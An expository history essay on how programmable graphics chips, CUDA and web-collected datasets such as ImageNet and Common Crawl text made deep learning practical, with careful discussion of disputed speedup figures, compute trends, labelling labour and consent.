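Graphics chips had this design years before anyone outside graphics could easily use it. Early graphics cards had each stage of the pipeline wired in, so a game could supply triangles and textures but could not change the calculation. Games makers wanted more realistic light and surfaces, so manufacturers began to let them supply small programs, called shaders, to run for each vertex or pixel. Lindholm and colleagues date the first chip with programmable vertex processing, Nvidia's GeForce 3, to 2001. In 2002 ATI, Nvidia's main rival, released the Radeon 9700, whose pixel programs could work with fractional numbers of widely varying size, as neural networks need.

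These programs could still only draw, so researchers had to express their calculations as drawing operations. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, did this for a network that looked for text in images. They stored the weights as one texture and the inputs as another, then had a Radeon 9700 draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. For the pixel in row i and column j, the card multiplied row i of the weights by column j of the inputs, pair by pair, and added the products. The resulting "colour" was one entry of the matrix product. A second drawing pass applied the activation curve, and the result became a texture for the next layer. The program ran a network that they had already trained. Setting up the textures took 88% of its time on the card, while the matrix multiplication took less than 6%.

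Steinkraus and colleagues went further and trained a network this way, using about twenty pixel programs for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates. Oh and Jung, in Korea, seem to have had the idea at nearly the same time. Microsoft's patent application, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, has a priority date of 9 December 2003, and the journal received Oh and Jung's paper four weeks later.

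Training demanded more of the hardware than running a finished network. Steinkraus and colleagues found that an ATI card that stored numbers in 24 bits had about twice the CPU's error rate. Each change to a weight is tiny compared with the weight itself, and rounding at that precision loses part of many changes. An Nvidia card with 32-bit numbers matched the CPU. Addition was also awkward, because the calculation for one pixel could not use another pixel's result, so summing a row of products took a series of extra drawing passes.

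Few machine learning researchers knew enough about graphics to work like this. Buck, Foley and colleagues at Stanford addressed this in *Brook for GPUs* (2004) by extending the programming language C. The programmer wrote a function, called a kernel, and applied it to a stream, an array whose elements the chip could process at the same time. Brook translated the kernel into pixel programs and the stream into textures. According to Stanford's *Brook Language* page, the design also encouraged programmers to do as much computation as possible on nearby data, which raises arithmetic intensity. But the chip was still designed for drawing, and a pixel program could write its result only to its own pixel.

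Ian Buck, who worked on both Brook and the 2005 neural network, had moved to Nvidia by then. Nvidia announced CUDA alongside the GeForce 8800 chip in November 2006 and made the programming tools generally available in 2007. With CUDA, a programmer writes an ordinary C function for one thread, and each thread uses its own number to pick its data. To add two arrays of a million numbers, a conventional program loops a million times, while a CUDA program runs a million threads that each add one pair. Threads could also write anywhere in the card's memory and share data with their neighbours, which pixel programs could not do.

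Graphics chips once had separate processors for vertices and pixels. Scenes with large triangles left the vertex processors idle, and scenes with small ones left the pixel processors idle. Lindholm and colleagues explain that Nvidia solved this problem by replacing both with a single kind of processor that could do either job, and that making the processor general enough for both opened the way to other kinds of computing.

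### Did Nvidia invent the GPU in 1999?

Understanding AI credits Nvidia with making the first GPU, and Lindholm and colleagues, who worked for Nvidia, say it was the GeForce 256. The claim depends on a definition that Nvidia published with the chip. According to that definition, which DV Hardware quotes, a GPU is a single chip that handles vertices, lighting, triangles and rendering, and processes at least 10 million polygons a second. The GeForce 256 processed 15 million.

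Others used the abbreviation "GPU" before Nvidia did. The graphics analyst Jon Peddie traces it to Sony's first PlayStation, in 1994. Peddie (2018) recounts in *Is it Time to Rename the GPU?* that a company called TriTech then used it in 1996 for a "geometry processor unit". Electronic Design adds that 3Dlabs, a maker of professional graphics chips, introduced its own GPU in 1997, which worked alongside a separate drawing chip. Vice quotes Peddie calling the 1999 invention "Nvidia's mythology". Tedium (2021) reports the opposing argument that the PlayStation's chip was not a true GPU, because a GPU must handle full three-dimensional graphics, including the vertex and lighting stages.

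Nvidia's claim that the GeForce 256 was the first GPU is fair if it means the first mass-market chip with the whole graphics pipeline on it, but both the name and three-dimensional graphics chips already existed. The date matters little for neural networks, because the GeForce 256's stages were wired in. The features that researchers relied on arrived between 2001 and 2006, some of them first on ATI's chips.

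### Who paid for the chips

Steinkraus and colleagues chose graphics cards for a practical reason. One of them had worked with several kinds of special hardware for machine learning that proved expensive, badly documented and obsolete within a few years. A high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and the next generation would run the same program faster.

Graphics chips were cheap because of games. *GPU Gems 2* points out that manufacturers were building tens of millions of graphics processors a year, which kept the design cost per chip low. Players also kept buying faster cards. Owens and colleagues put the yearly growth in graphics performance at 1.7 to 2.3 times, against about 1.4 for CPUs. Over five years, even the lower rate compounds to 14 times, against about 5 for CPUs. Their example of a top card, Nvidia's GeForce 7900 GTX, sold for $378 in October 2006 and could move 51.2 GB of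 data a second, six times as much as a fast Intel processor of the period.

Nvidia gambled by making its chips programmable for other work with CUDA, which game players had not asked for. In a New Yorker article quoted by Understanding AI, the podcaster Ben Gilbert said the company was spending billions on "an obscure corner of academic and scientific computing". By the end of 2008, a bad year for shares generally, Nvidia's stock had fallen by 70%. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years.

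Geoffrey Hinton was among the early users of CUDA, with which his group trained a speech recognition network in 2009. He told about a thousand machine learning researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, then wrote to the company about his recommendation and asked for a free card. Nvidia turned him down, but his students could use the same GeForce cards that gamers bought.

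## How much faster did graphics chips make training?

Published figures range from 2.5 to 115 times faster. They vary partly because a speedup is the time a task takes on the CPU divided by its time on the GPU, so a slow CPU program raises the figure just as much as a fast GPU program does.

### What neural network researchers reported

The first attempts, before CUDA, produced uneven speedups. In a history of his own research group in Switzerland, Schmidhuber (2021) puts the speedup at 20 times for Oh and Jung's 2004 network, but at only 4 times for the convolutional network that Chellapilla and colleagues trained in 2006.

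Raina and colleagues compared a GTX 280 graphics card with a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU. They used the faster of two highly tuned matrix libraries on the CPU and included the time spent copying data to the card. The table gives their times for training one fully connected layer on a million image patches.

| Connections in the layer | CPU | GPU | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
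| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| 36.9 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45.1 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

With ten million examples, training the largest layer would have taken two weeks on the CPU and under five hours on the GPU. The speedup fell to about ten times for locally connected networks, in which each unit takes input from only one patch of the image, because these networks split the work into many small matrices.

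In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used the same card in a computer with a quad-core Intel CPU. The forward and backward passes ran 40 times faster on the card. Their best network trained for 114.5 hours and would have needed about six months at a fortieth of the speed. They wrote that training such big networks on CPUs was "next to impossible".

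Scherer and Behnke's *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (2009) reports the largest speedups, 95 to 115 times, using a GTX 285, a slightly faster card. One of their biggest networks took 34.1 milliseconds to learn from one example on the GPU and 3,751.8 milliseconds on the CPU. At those rates, a million examples would take nine and a half hours on the GPU and 43 days on the CPU. But the CPU program was single-threaded, so it used only one of the Intel Core i7 940's four cores.

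### Intel's measurement

Lee and colleagues at Intel tested claims that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times faster than CPUs. They chose 14 routines that suit parallel chips, such as sorting, simulating fluids and pricing financial options. They tuned each routine for both Nvidia's GTX 280 GPU and Intel's Core i7-960 CPU, or used the best existing code. The GPU was 2.5 times faster on average.

Two of the 14 routines account for most of the computation in a neural network. In matrix multiplication, the GPU performed 364 billion operations a second, 3.9 times as many as the CPU's 94 billion. In convolution, the GPU processed 3.5 billion pixels a second, 2.8 times as many as the CPU's 1.25 billion. Among the other routines, the CPU was faster at sorting and at one physics calculation, while the GPU was 14.9 times faster at detecting collisions between objects because it could use its texture-lookup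 circuits.

Intel sold CPUs, so it had an interest in finding a small GPU speedup. But Lee and colleagues left out the time for moving data to and from the card, which favoured the GPU, and they described their GPU results as an upper bound on what real applications would see.

### Why the numbers differ

The GTX 280's peak speed was 3 to 9 times that of the Core i7-960. If a program does little except arithmetic and uses both chips fully, its speedup on the GTX 280 must fall in or near that range. Raina and colleagues used a dual-core CPU with about half the peak speed of a four-core chip, which raises the range to 6 to 18 times. Their speedup of 72.6 times is far above that, so their CPU must have been running well below its capacity.

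Raina and colleagues' own timings support this. From the second row of the table to the third, the number of connections grew 8.8 times. The GPU's time grew 7.5 times, but the CPU's grew 31 times. They attribute the higher speedup to the GPU keeping more threads busy when matrices are large, but that effect saved the GPU only about 15% of its time per connection. Most of the jump in speedup from 16 to 68 came from the CPU taking longer per connection. A program can avoid this slowdown in matrix multiplication by cutting the matrices into tiles that fit in the CPU's cache. In Intel's test, the CPU reached 92% of its peak speed.

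Tuning had similar effects elsewhere. An earlier study had reported that a GPU simulated fluids 114 times faster than a CPU. Lee and colleagues spread the CPU version over several threads, reorganized its memory use and made it process several numbers per instruction, after which the GPU was only 5 times faster. Most of their routines ran three to four times faster on the Core i7 just from using all four cores.

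Cireşan and colleagues considered speeding up the CPU version by handling four numbers per instruction, but rejected it because the gain would be at most fourfold, which they thought "not enough". They also thought the work would be hard to divide among cores. At best, doing both would have made the CPU 16 times faster and cut the GPU's advantage from 40 times to 2.5. Nobody would have reached that speed, because their method updated the weights after every image and the cores would have had to exchange results constantly.

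Anderson, Catanzaro and colleagues at Berkeley replied to Intel in *Considerations When Evaluating Microprocessor Platforms*. They agreed that a speedup over a slow, sequential program does not show that one chip is 100 times better than another. But they argued that researchers who reported such figures were mostly measuring how much they gained by rewriting an old program for a GPU. Rewriting it for a multicore CPU might also have helped, but a specialist in medical imaging, for instance, has no duty to try every chip.

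They also objected to Intel's method. It compared a GPU released in June 2008 with a CPU released 16 months later, in October 2009, and made with chip manufacturing almost a full generation newer. Lee and colleagues had not described their test data in detail, although the data can greatly affect the speed of some routines. In one study of matrices made up mostly of zeros, changing how the program stored the matrix made the same GPU 35 times faster.

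Anderson and colleagues preferred comparisons in which programmers picked the best algorithm for each chip, as in one for speech recognition. Compared with one core of a Core i7, the program ran 3.4 times faster on all four cores and 10.5 times faster on a GTX 280. The GPU was therefore about 3 times as fast as the whole CPU, close to Intel's average. Intel and Microsoft helped fund the Berkeley group's research, and Nvidia was an affiliate of its laboratory.

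Chip for chip, a GPU of 2008 was probably about three or four times faster than a good CPU at the arithmetic of neural networks. Against the CPU programs that researchers actually had, it was 10 to 115 times faster, and this larger speedup had more effect on which experiments they could try. A researcher who could call a ready-made matrix routine on a graphics card got the speedup without becoming an expert in CPU caches. Popular claims that GPUs made training "hundreds of times faster" exceed all of these training measurements.

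### A record with 60,000 images

Cireşan and colleagues' experiment also shows how much computing power could achieve without data from the web. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Neural networks had been tested on it for more than a decade, and the best recent results came from complicated methods. Some used convolutional networks, some first trained each layer separately on unlabelled images, and others combined neural networks with support vector machines.

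They went back to plain, fully connected networks and ordinary backpropagation, but made the networks bigger, with between 1.34 million and 12.11 million weights. To stop them from memorising the digits, the program applied new distortions to the whole training set before each pass. It rotated, stretched and slanted each image, and added wobbles that imitate the small uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand. It rotated 1s and 7s by at most 7.5 degrees, half the limit for other digits, because those two are easy to confuse.

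Four of the five networks had two to five hidden layers, and their error fell steadily with size, from 0.49% for the smallest to 0.35% for the largest. The fifth had nine hidden layers but fewer weights than the largest, and its error was 0.44%. The best previous result was 0.39%, only 4 more errors in 10,000 digits than the largest network made, which is too small a difference to prove that the new method was better. The improvement over earlier plain networks is clearer, since one with a single hidden layer of 800 units had made twice as many errors as the largest network.

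Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their result supports this for handwritten digits, because the learning procedure was old and the dataset was small. But the result also depended heavily on distorting the training images. Training the largest network took more than 10^15 weight updates, or over 80 million distorted images made from 60,000 originals. The GPU's computing power in effect supplied extra training data. This was possible because people know which changes leave a 7 looking like a 7. No similar set of changes could turn pictures of one breed of dog into pictures of another, so the result is little guide to how many photographs a network needs to recognise thousands of kinds of object.

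Schmidhuber's group then moved to convolutional networks on GPUs, with a reported speedup of 60 times, and entered contests. Schmidhuber lists four wins in a row, all before AlexNet's victory:

| Contest | Date |
|---|---|
| Chinese handwriting | May 2011 |
| Traffic signs | August 2011 |
| Dividing images into regions | Spring 2012 |
| Finding dividing cells in images of breast tissue | September 2012 |

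In the traffic sign contest, the network misread 0.56% of the signs, compared with an average of 1.16% for people and 1.69% for the next best program, from LeCun's team. Schmidhuber has long argued that his group deserves more credit for deep learning, so his account is partisan. Still, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) independently cites the traffic sign win and the digit results as reasons to date the deep learning era from 2010 instead of 2012.

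These wins needed little computation. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training the traffic sign networks took about 10^15 FLOP, roughly 1/500 of its estimate for AlexNet. GPUs and modest, specialised datasets were therefore enough for neural networks to beat their rivals on narrow tasks a year before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition.

### Sixteen thousand cores and twelve graphics cards

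Google instead used images from the web and no GPUs. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion weights, over ten times as many as in other large networks they knew of. The frames were unlabelled, and the network learned by compressing each one and trying to rebuild it. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores.

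No single machine could handle the network, so Le and colleagues split each copy across 169 machines and ran five copies at once, each on a different fifth of the data. Every copy sent its weight changes to a central set of servers and fetched the latest weights from them, without waiting for the others. Copies therefore often worked from slightly outdated weights, the problem that had led Raina and colleagues to prefer a GPU. Le and colleagues accepted this because otherwise one slow machine would have held up all the rest.

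One unit in the trained network responded to faces. It told faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "not a face". Other units responded to cats and to human bodies. Le and colleagues then removed the frames in which a standard program found faces and trained the network again. The best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, no better than a simple filter, so the ability came from the faces in the data. After further training on labelled images from ImageNet, the network picked the right one of 22,000 categories 15.8% of the time, a 70% improvement on the previous best.

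So a very large network could be trained without GPUs. By Epoch AI's estimates, this run used 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP, more than AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17. But few laboratories had 1,000 machines. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (commodity off-the-shelf high-performance computing), Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) tried to repeat the result on hardware that others could buy. They trained a network with 1.8 billion weights in a couple of days on three machines, each with four GTX 680 graphics cards. Its best face unit reached 88.2% accuracy.

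The ratio of 1,000 machines to 3 reflects more than the difference between the chips. Google's cluster could in theory have done about 400 trillion operations a second, if each core had the peak speed of a core in Intel's Core i7-960. Twelve GTX 680s could do about 12 trillion, based on the roughly one trillion each that Coates and colleagues measured for matrix multiplication. But the Google run averaged just over 2 trillion, if Epoch AI's estimate is right. The cluster probably lost most of its potential speed passing numbers between machines.

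Communication was the main difficulty for Coates and colleagues too. Copying 250 million weights to another machine over an ordinary network takes at least 8 seconds, while a GPU can work out the changes to those weights for one image in milliseconds. They therefore gave each card its own part of the image and linked the machines with Infiniband, a fast connection used in supercomputers. The comparison has other flaws. They designed their network a little differently and trained it one stage at a time, and one of Coates's colleagues, Bryan Catanzaro, who had also signed the Berkeley reply to Intel, now worked for Nvidia. Even so, the gap is so large that these flaws are unlikely to explain all of it.

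They then trained a network with 11 billion weights on 16 machines, using the same 10 million images and much the same method. Graphics cards had made networks of this size affordable, but its best units did worse than the smaller network's, scoring 86.5% on faces, 74.5% on bodies and 69.4% on cats, against 88.2%, 80.2% and 73.0%.

### Did training compute jump when GPUs arrived?

If GPUs changed what researchers could do, the total arithmetic used in training should have started growing faster. Sevilla and colleagues estimated this total, called training compute, for 123 notable machine learning systems from 1952 to 2022. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010, it doubled about every 6 months.

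The trend became steeper, but Sevilla and colleagues found "no noticeable discontinuities" between the two periods, and starting the second period in 2012 instead of 2010 hardly altered the results. The early trend is uncertain because it rests on only 19 systems spread over almost six decades. The estimates also cover only each system's final training run, not the trial runs before it.

A one-time switch to faster chips does not easily explain why training compute grew faster after 2010. Suppose GPUs had given everyone a single 40-fold gain in 2010, after which the old trend continued. Over the next twelve years, training compute would have grown about 4,300-fold, compared with about 110-fold without the switch. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute for most systems after 2010 doubled every 5.7 months, a rate that multiplies it by about 40 million over twelve years.

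The timing also does not fit a simple switch to graphics chips. Researchers had trained networks on graphics cards since 2005, but training compute did not start growing faster until about 2010, when the practice was already common. The only abrupt rise in the data came in late 2015, when AlphaGo, a program for playing the board game Go, and other systems from large companies began to use 100 to 1,000 times more compute than expected from the earlier trend. Sevilla and colleagues attribute this rise to bigger budgets, though they are not confident that these systems form a separate group.

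Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, and that this growth also came mostly from higher spending and less from better hardware. According to its *Data on AI Models* (2025), the biggest factor since 2018 has probably been the number of chips in each training cluster. GPUs may still have helped to start the spending, because they made it cheap to find out that larger networks worked better, and developers could add more GPUs as budgets grew. The trend alone is not enough to tell how much GPUs contributed to the spending, since good results would have attracted money whatever chips had produced them.

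Growth in training compute has not slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.5 times as much computing each year as the year before. These two rates multiply to about 5.2, so spending accounts for much more of the recent growth than better chips do.

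## How was the web turned into training data?

Extra computing power helps only if there are examples to train on. By 2009 the photo-sharing site Flickr held more than 3 billion photographs, according to *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009). But a network learns to recognise objects from pictures labelled with the right answer, and most photographs on the web have a file name or a caption at best. People had to collect the pictures, throw most of them away and label the rest. Web text needs little labelling but a lot of filtering.

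### Image collections before ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li had already built an image collection, Caltech 101, as a doctoral student. She took candidate images from Google's image search and checked them herself over a few months. Researchers usually trained their programs on only 15 to 30 Caltech 101 images per category, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

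For *80 Million Tiny Images* (2008), Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman entered tens of thousands of nouns into search engines, shrank the resulting images to 32 by 32 pixels, and kept them without checking them.

| Collection | Images | Categories | Who checked the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 | about 9,000 | 101 | Li |
| PASCAL VOC 2010, a European contest | 19,737 | 20 | a small group of annotators |
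| 80 Million Tiny Images | 79 million | about 76,000 | nobody |
| ImageNet in 2009 | 3.2 million | 5,247 | paid workers online |
| ImageNet in 2014 | 14.2 million | 21,841 | paid workers online |

Hsu's claim that ImageNet was larger than any earlier image dataset "by several orders of magnitude" is true only of datasets that people had checked. Deng and colleagues guessed that 10 to 25% of the pictures in a typical category of Tiny Images, an earlier unchecked dataset, matched that category. That would be 8 to 20 million correct pictures, about as many as ImageNet ended up with, but nobody knew which ones they were.

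Deng and colleagues also tested whether checking the pictures improved recognition. They shrank pictures of animals to Tiny Images size, and a program named the animal in a new picture by taking a vote among the labels of the 100 most similar stored pictures. The program did better with checked pictures than with raw search results. A program that compared full-size pictures in more detail did better still, even with only 100 pictures per category. Since both the pictures and the method changed, that comparison doesn't show how much each one helped.

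### Making ImageNet

Li became an assistant professor at Princeton in January 2007. According to Princeton Engineering, her office was next to that of Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who had spent twenty years on WordNet. The psychologist George Miller had started this database of English words in 1985 to map how the mind organises vocabulary. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog, which is a kind of canine.

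Li took her categories from WordNet's nouns, leaving out intangible ones such as "truth". This gave her separate categories for the two meanings of "bank" and for 147 kinds of dog. So ImageNet, the dataset best known for helping machines learn without hand-written knowledge, relied on such knowledge for its categories. But Li and Deng (2017) remarked in *Where have we been?*, a talk marking the end of the contest, that researchers who used ImageNet mostly ignored WordNet's hierarchy.

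The team next looked for candidate pictures. ImageNet (2009), the team's conference poster, lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr as sources. A search engine returned at most about a thousand images per query, so the team searched for every synonym in a set and added words from the parent category, turning "whippet" into "whippet dog". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. These searches produced an average of more than 10,000 candidates per category, most of them wrong. About 80% of the results for bottlenose dolphin were right, but only 1% of those for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

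People then had to check the candidates. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, estimated the work like this:

40,000 categories × 10,000 images × 3 checkers ÷ 2 images per second = 600 million seconds.

That is about 19 years, and she concluded on her slide that "no graduate students would want to do this project!" Understanding AI puts it at more than 18 years and presents this as the time the project would have taken with student labour, but the calculation is for one person working day and night. The same work would take one person 83 years at 2,000 hours a year, or forty students about eight years at ten hours a week each. At $10 an hour, the wage Li first had in mind for undergraduates, it would have cost about $1.7 million.

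The team also considered letting a program choose the pictures, but decided against it because a dataset made that way could be no better than the best programs of the time.

In 2008 the ImageNet team found Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone could post small tasks and pay strangers to do them. Each worker saw a definition, a link to Wikipedia and a page of candidate pictures, and clicked on the pictures that matched the definition. Some workers did not read the definition, so they could choose the wrong pictures for a word like "keyboard", which in WordNet can also mean a rack for hanging keys. The team added a quiz on the definition to address this.

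Workers also disagreed, and they disagreed more about some categories than others. Deng and colleagues therefore let the number of votes vary. For each category, at least ten people voted on a random sample of the pictures. From these votes a program calculated how likely a picture was to be correct after any given combination of yes and no votes. For every other picture in the category, it went on collecting votes until this probability reached a set threshold. The probabilities for two of the categories were:

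| Votes so far | Probability for "cat" | Probability for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |

If the threshold were 0.95 (an invented figure), two yes votes would be enough to accept a picture of a cat, while a picture of a Burmese cat would need more than three.

To measure accuracy, the team had other people check the pictures in 80 categories, drawn at random from different levels of the hierarchy, and 99.7% were correct. Russakovsky and colleagues later looked through 1,500 test images from the contest and found five errors. These checks tested only whether the object was somewhere in the picture. A photograph of a desk might show a keyboard, a lamp and a mug, yet ImageNet gave it one label. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites later work that treats this as a basic flaw. The contest reduced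 the problem by accepting an answer if the label was among a program's five best guesses.

The collection grew from zero images in July 2008 to 3 million that December and 11 million in April 2010. In all, 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part. Li wrote that for two years her laboratory was "on the knife-edge of our finances".

### The part that the contest used

When researchers say they trained a model "on ImageNet", they usually mean the set from the 2012 contest, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). That set had 1,281,167 training images, about 9% of the whole collection, in 1,000 categories with 732 to 1,300 images in each. The organizers added 50,000 images for tuning and 100,000 for testing, and kept the test answers secret.

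The organisers drew these categories at random in 2010, then removed the obscure ones and made sure that no category contained another. In 2011 they replaced 321, such as "New Zealand beach", because entrants now also had to mark where the object was in the picture. In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds. This brought the number of breeds to 120, almost one category in eight, and made the contest a hard test of fine distinctions.

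### Text from the web

Text used to train a program to predict the next word already contains the right answers, so people don't have to label it. They still have to choose which text to keep, and the usual methods for doing this differ a good deal.

In 2006 Thorsten Brants and Alex Franz of Google turned about a trillion words of public web pages into a set of counts called *Web 1T 5-gram*. They released it through the Linguistic Data Consortium, the body that grew out of Jelinek's request to DARPA. The set listed sequences of up to five words and the number of times each had occurred, without the pages themselves. Brants and Franz treated any word seen fewer than 200 times as unknown and dropped any sequence seen fewer than 40 times, which left about 13.6 million distinct words and 1.2 billion five-word sequences. These cutoffs removed misspellings but also rare names.

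Volunteers filter Wikipedia by removing claims that lack a published source and deleting articles that break the rules. The text is clean, but there is not much of it. Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion tokens when the AI company OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 in 2020.

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation founded in 2007, copies billions of web pages at a time and gives the copies away. It supplied 410 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the dataset assembled to train GPT-3. Much of the raw text is menus, error messages, advertisements and repeats, so its users have to clean it.

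Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues at Google did this with fixed rules in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, and dropped pages containing curly brackets (a sign of computer code) or any word on a list of obscenities. They also removed repeated passages and pages that did not seem to be in English. These rules reduced one month's crawl to about 750 GB. The language check alone would have left about 6.1 TB, but a model trained on that larger version scored lower on every test.

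Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined the cleaned text in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) and found that the list of obscenities also removed a disproportionate share of pages by and about minorities, including many non-obscene pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

OpenAI used a learned filter for GPT-3, much like the one Graham had used on his junk mail. It trained a program to tell trusted text (Wikipedia, books, and web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had recommended) from raw Common Crawl pages, then mostly kept the crawled pages that resembled the trusted text. This cut 45 TB of compressed text to 570 GB. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the Wikipedia text more than three times over, but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text, because it thought the better text was worth repeating.

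### How large is "internet-scale"?

"Internet-scale" is a fair description of the text data, but it exaggerates the size of the image data behind the turn to deep learning. The 2012 training set had about 1/2,300 as many images as Deng and colleagues thought Flickr alone held in 2009, and even the full ImageNet had only about 1/200 as many. Google's 2007 language model, which used no neural network, had learned from 2 trillion tokens. Neural networks still caught on in images before language, which suggests that the quantity of web data alone was not enough to bring them in.

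The web mainly made it possible to select images for ImageNet. It supplied the photographs, the search engines that found a few thousand images that might show a walrus, and an online marketplace for hiring people to look at each one.

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) cites studies showing that most of the contest's images came from Europe and the United States, and that programs trained on them had trouble with pictures from elsewhere.

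### The people who did the labelling

Mechanical Turk was cheap because its workers earned little. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks for *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*. The median worker made about $2 an hour, and only 4% made more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average employer paid more than $11 an hour, but lower-paying employers posted far more work. Workers also spent unpaid time looking for tasks and doing tasks that employers then rejected. The records run from 2014 to 2017, cover every kind of task, and come from workers who chose to install a tracking program, so they are only a rough guide to what ImageNet's labellers earned.

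Amazon and its supporters have replied that Mechanical Turk was never meant to provide a full-time job and that workers chose to accept the pay. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, answers that she "had no meaningful choice", because an illness in 2015 had left her needing work she could do at home. She wrote in response to Amazon's announcement that it would close the site on 30 September 2026. People had been doing tasks on the site for a few cents each since 2005, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

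A related complaint is that nobody sees these workers. The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri call such labour "ghost work", and *Automating Ambiguity* argues that people intentionally leave it out of accounts of computer vision. The complaint is only partly fair to ImageNet. Its makers named Mechanical Turk in the first paragraph of their 2009 paper, and Li and Deng ended their 2017 list of contributors with "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers", though they named only the researchers individually.

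Li addressed the question of exploitation in her 2010 talk. One slide read, "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" The next slides showed a survey of who the workers were, with a typical Stanford graduate student's income marked. Li also pointed out that the project had hired more than 25,000 people during a recession. Neither point settles the matter, since how well off the workers were does not show what the tasks paid.

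### Categories and consent

WordNet includes insults, and ImageNet inherited some of them. The ImageNet team had removed categories that WordNet marked as offensive, but this missed many. Yang and colleagues, who included Li and Deng, reviewed the 2,832 categories of people. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 as unsafe, meaning either offensive or likely to offend when applied to a stranger's photograph, such as a category for a religion or a sexual orientation. Of the other 1,239, only 158 described something visible in a picture, which excluded categories such as "philanthropist". Yang and colleagues planned to remove the unsafe categories and recommended training only on the 158.

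The voting rule could not have caught this problem, because workers voted only on whether a picture matched a label, not on whether anyone should apply that label to a person. The problem hardly affected the contest, whose 1,000 categories included only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players.

Consent is a wider problem, because people appear in pictures of other things. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, found photographs in the contest set of women on beaches, apparently taken without their knowledge. They could match some of these women to their real names and jobs using a commercial face search. They also surveyed six large image collections and counted no pictures that people had agreed to contribute. Some dataset builders rely on Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a photographer's work. Prabhu and Birhane reply that such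 a licence covers the photographer's copyright but not the privacy of the person in the picture.

They also found that Tiny Images used racist and misogynistic slurs as categories for some of its pictures. After the press reported this in 2020, the collection's makers withdrew it. According to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), its makers explained that the 80 million images were too many and too small for people to inspect reliably, which made the collection impractical to repair.

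ImageNet's makers could correct their dataset after it was criticized. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) lists blurring people among the corrections. The ImageNet team tested this in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) by blurring the faces in the contest images and retraining a range of networks, which lost at most one percentage point of accuracy.

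## How much did more data help on its own?

Datasets and computing power usually grew together, so researchers cannot separate their effects from dates alone. They can measure the effect of data by keeping a program the same and changing only the number of examples it learns from. Language researchers ran one of the first large experiments of this kind in 2001, eight years before ImageNet appeared.

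### A billion words for one small task

In 2000 most language researchers were still comparing their programs on collections of about a million words, although the web held hundreds of billions. Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft wanted to build a better grammar checker. They first tried giving existing programs far more text rather than designing a cleverer one. They published the results in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001).

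The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". The program gets a sentence with the word blanked out and picks one of the candidates. As in predicting the next word, the right answers come from the text itself. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They tested the programs on a million words from the Wall Street Journal that they had kept out of the training text.

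The simplest program only stored counts. To fill a gap, it looked up the words just before and after the gap and picked the candidate that had occurred most often between them. If it had never seen that pair of neighbours, it used only the word before, then only the word after, and finally whichever candidate was most common overall.

Every program was still improving at the largest amount of text it could handle, which for all but one was the full billion words. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, reports that the worst program trained on about 20 million words beat the best program trained on one million. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the text grew tenfold. On a chart with a linear scale that stops at a million words, accuracy seems to level off, which may be why researchers had thought more text would help little.

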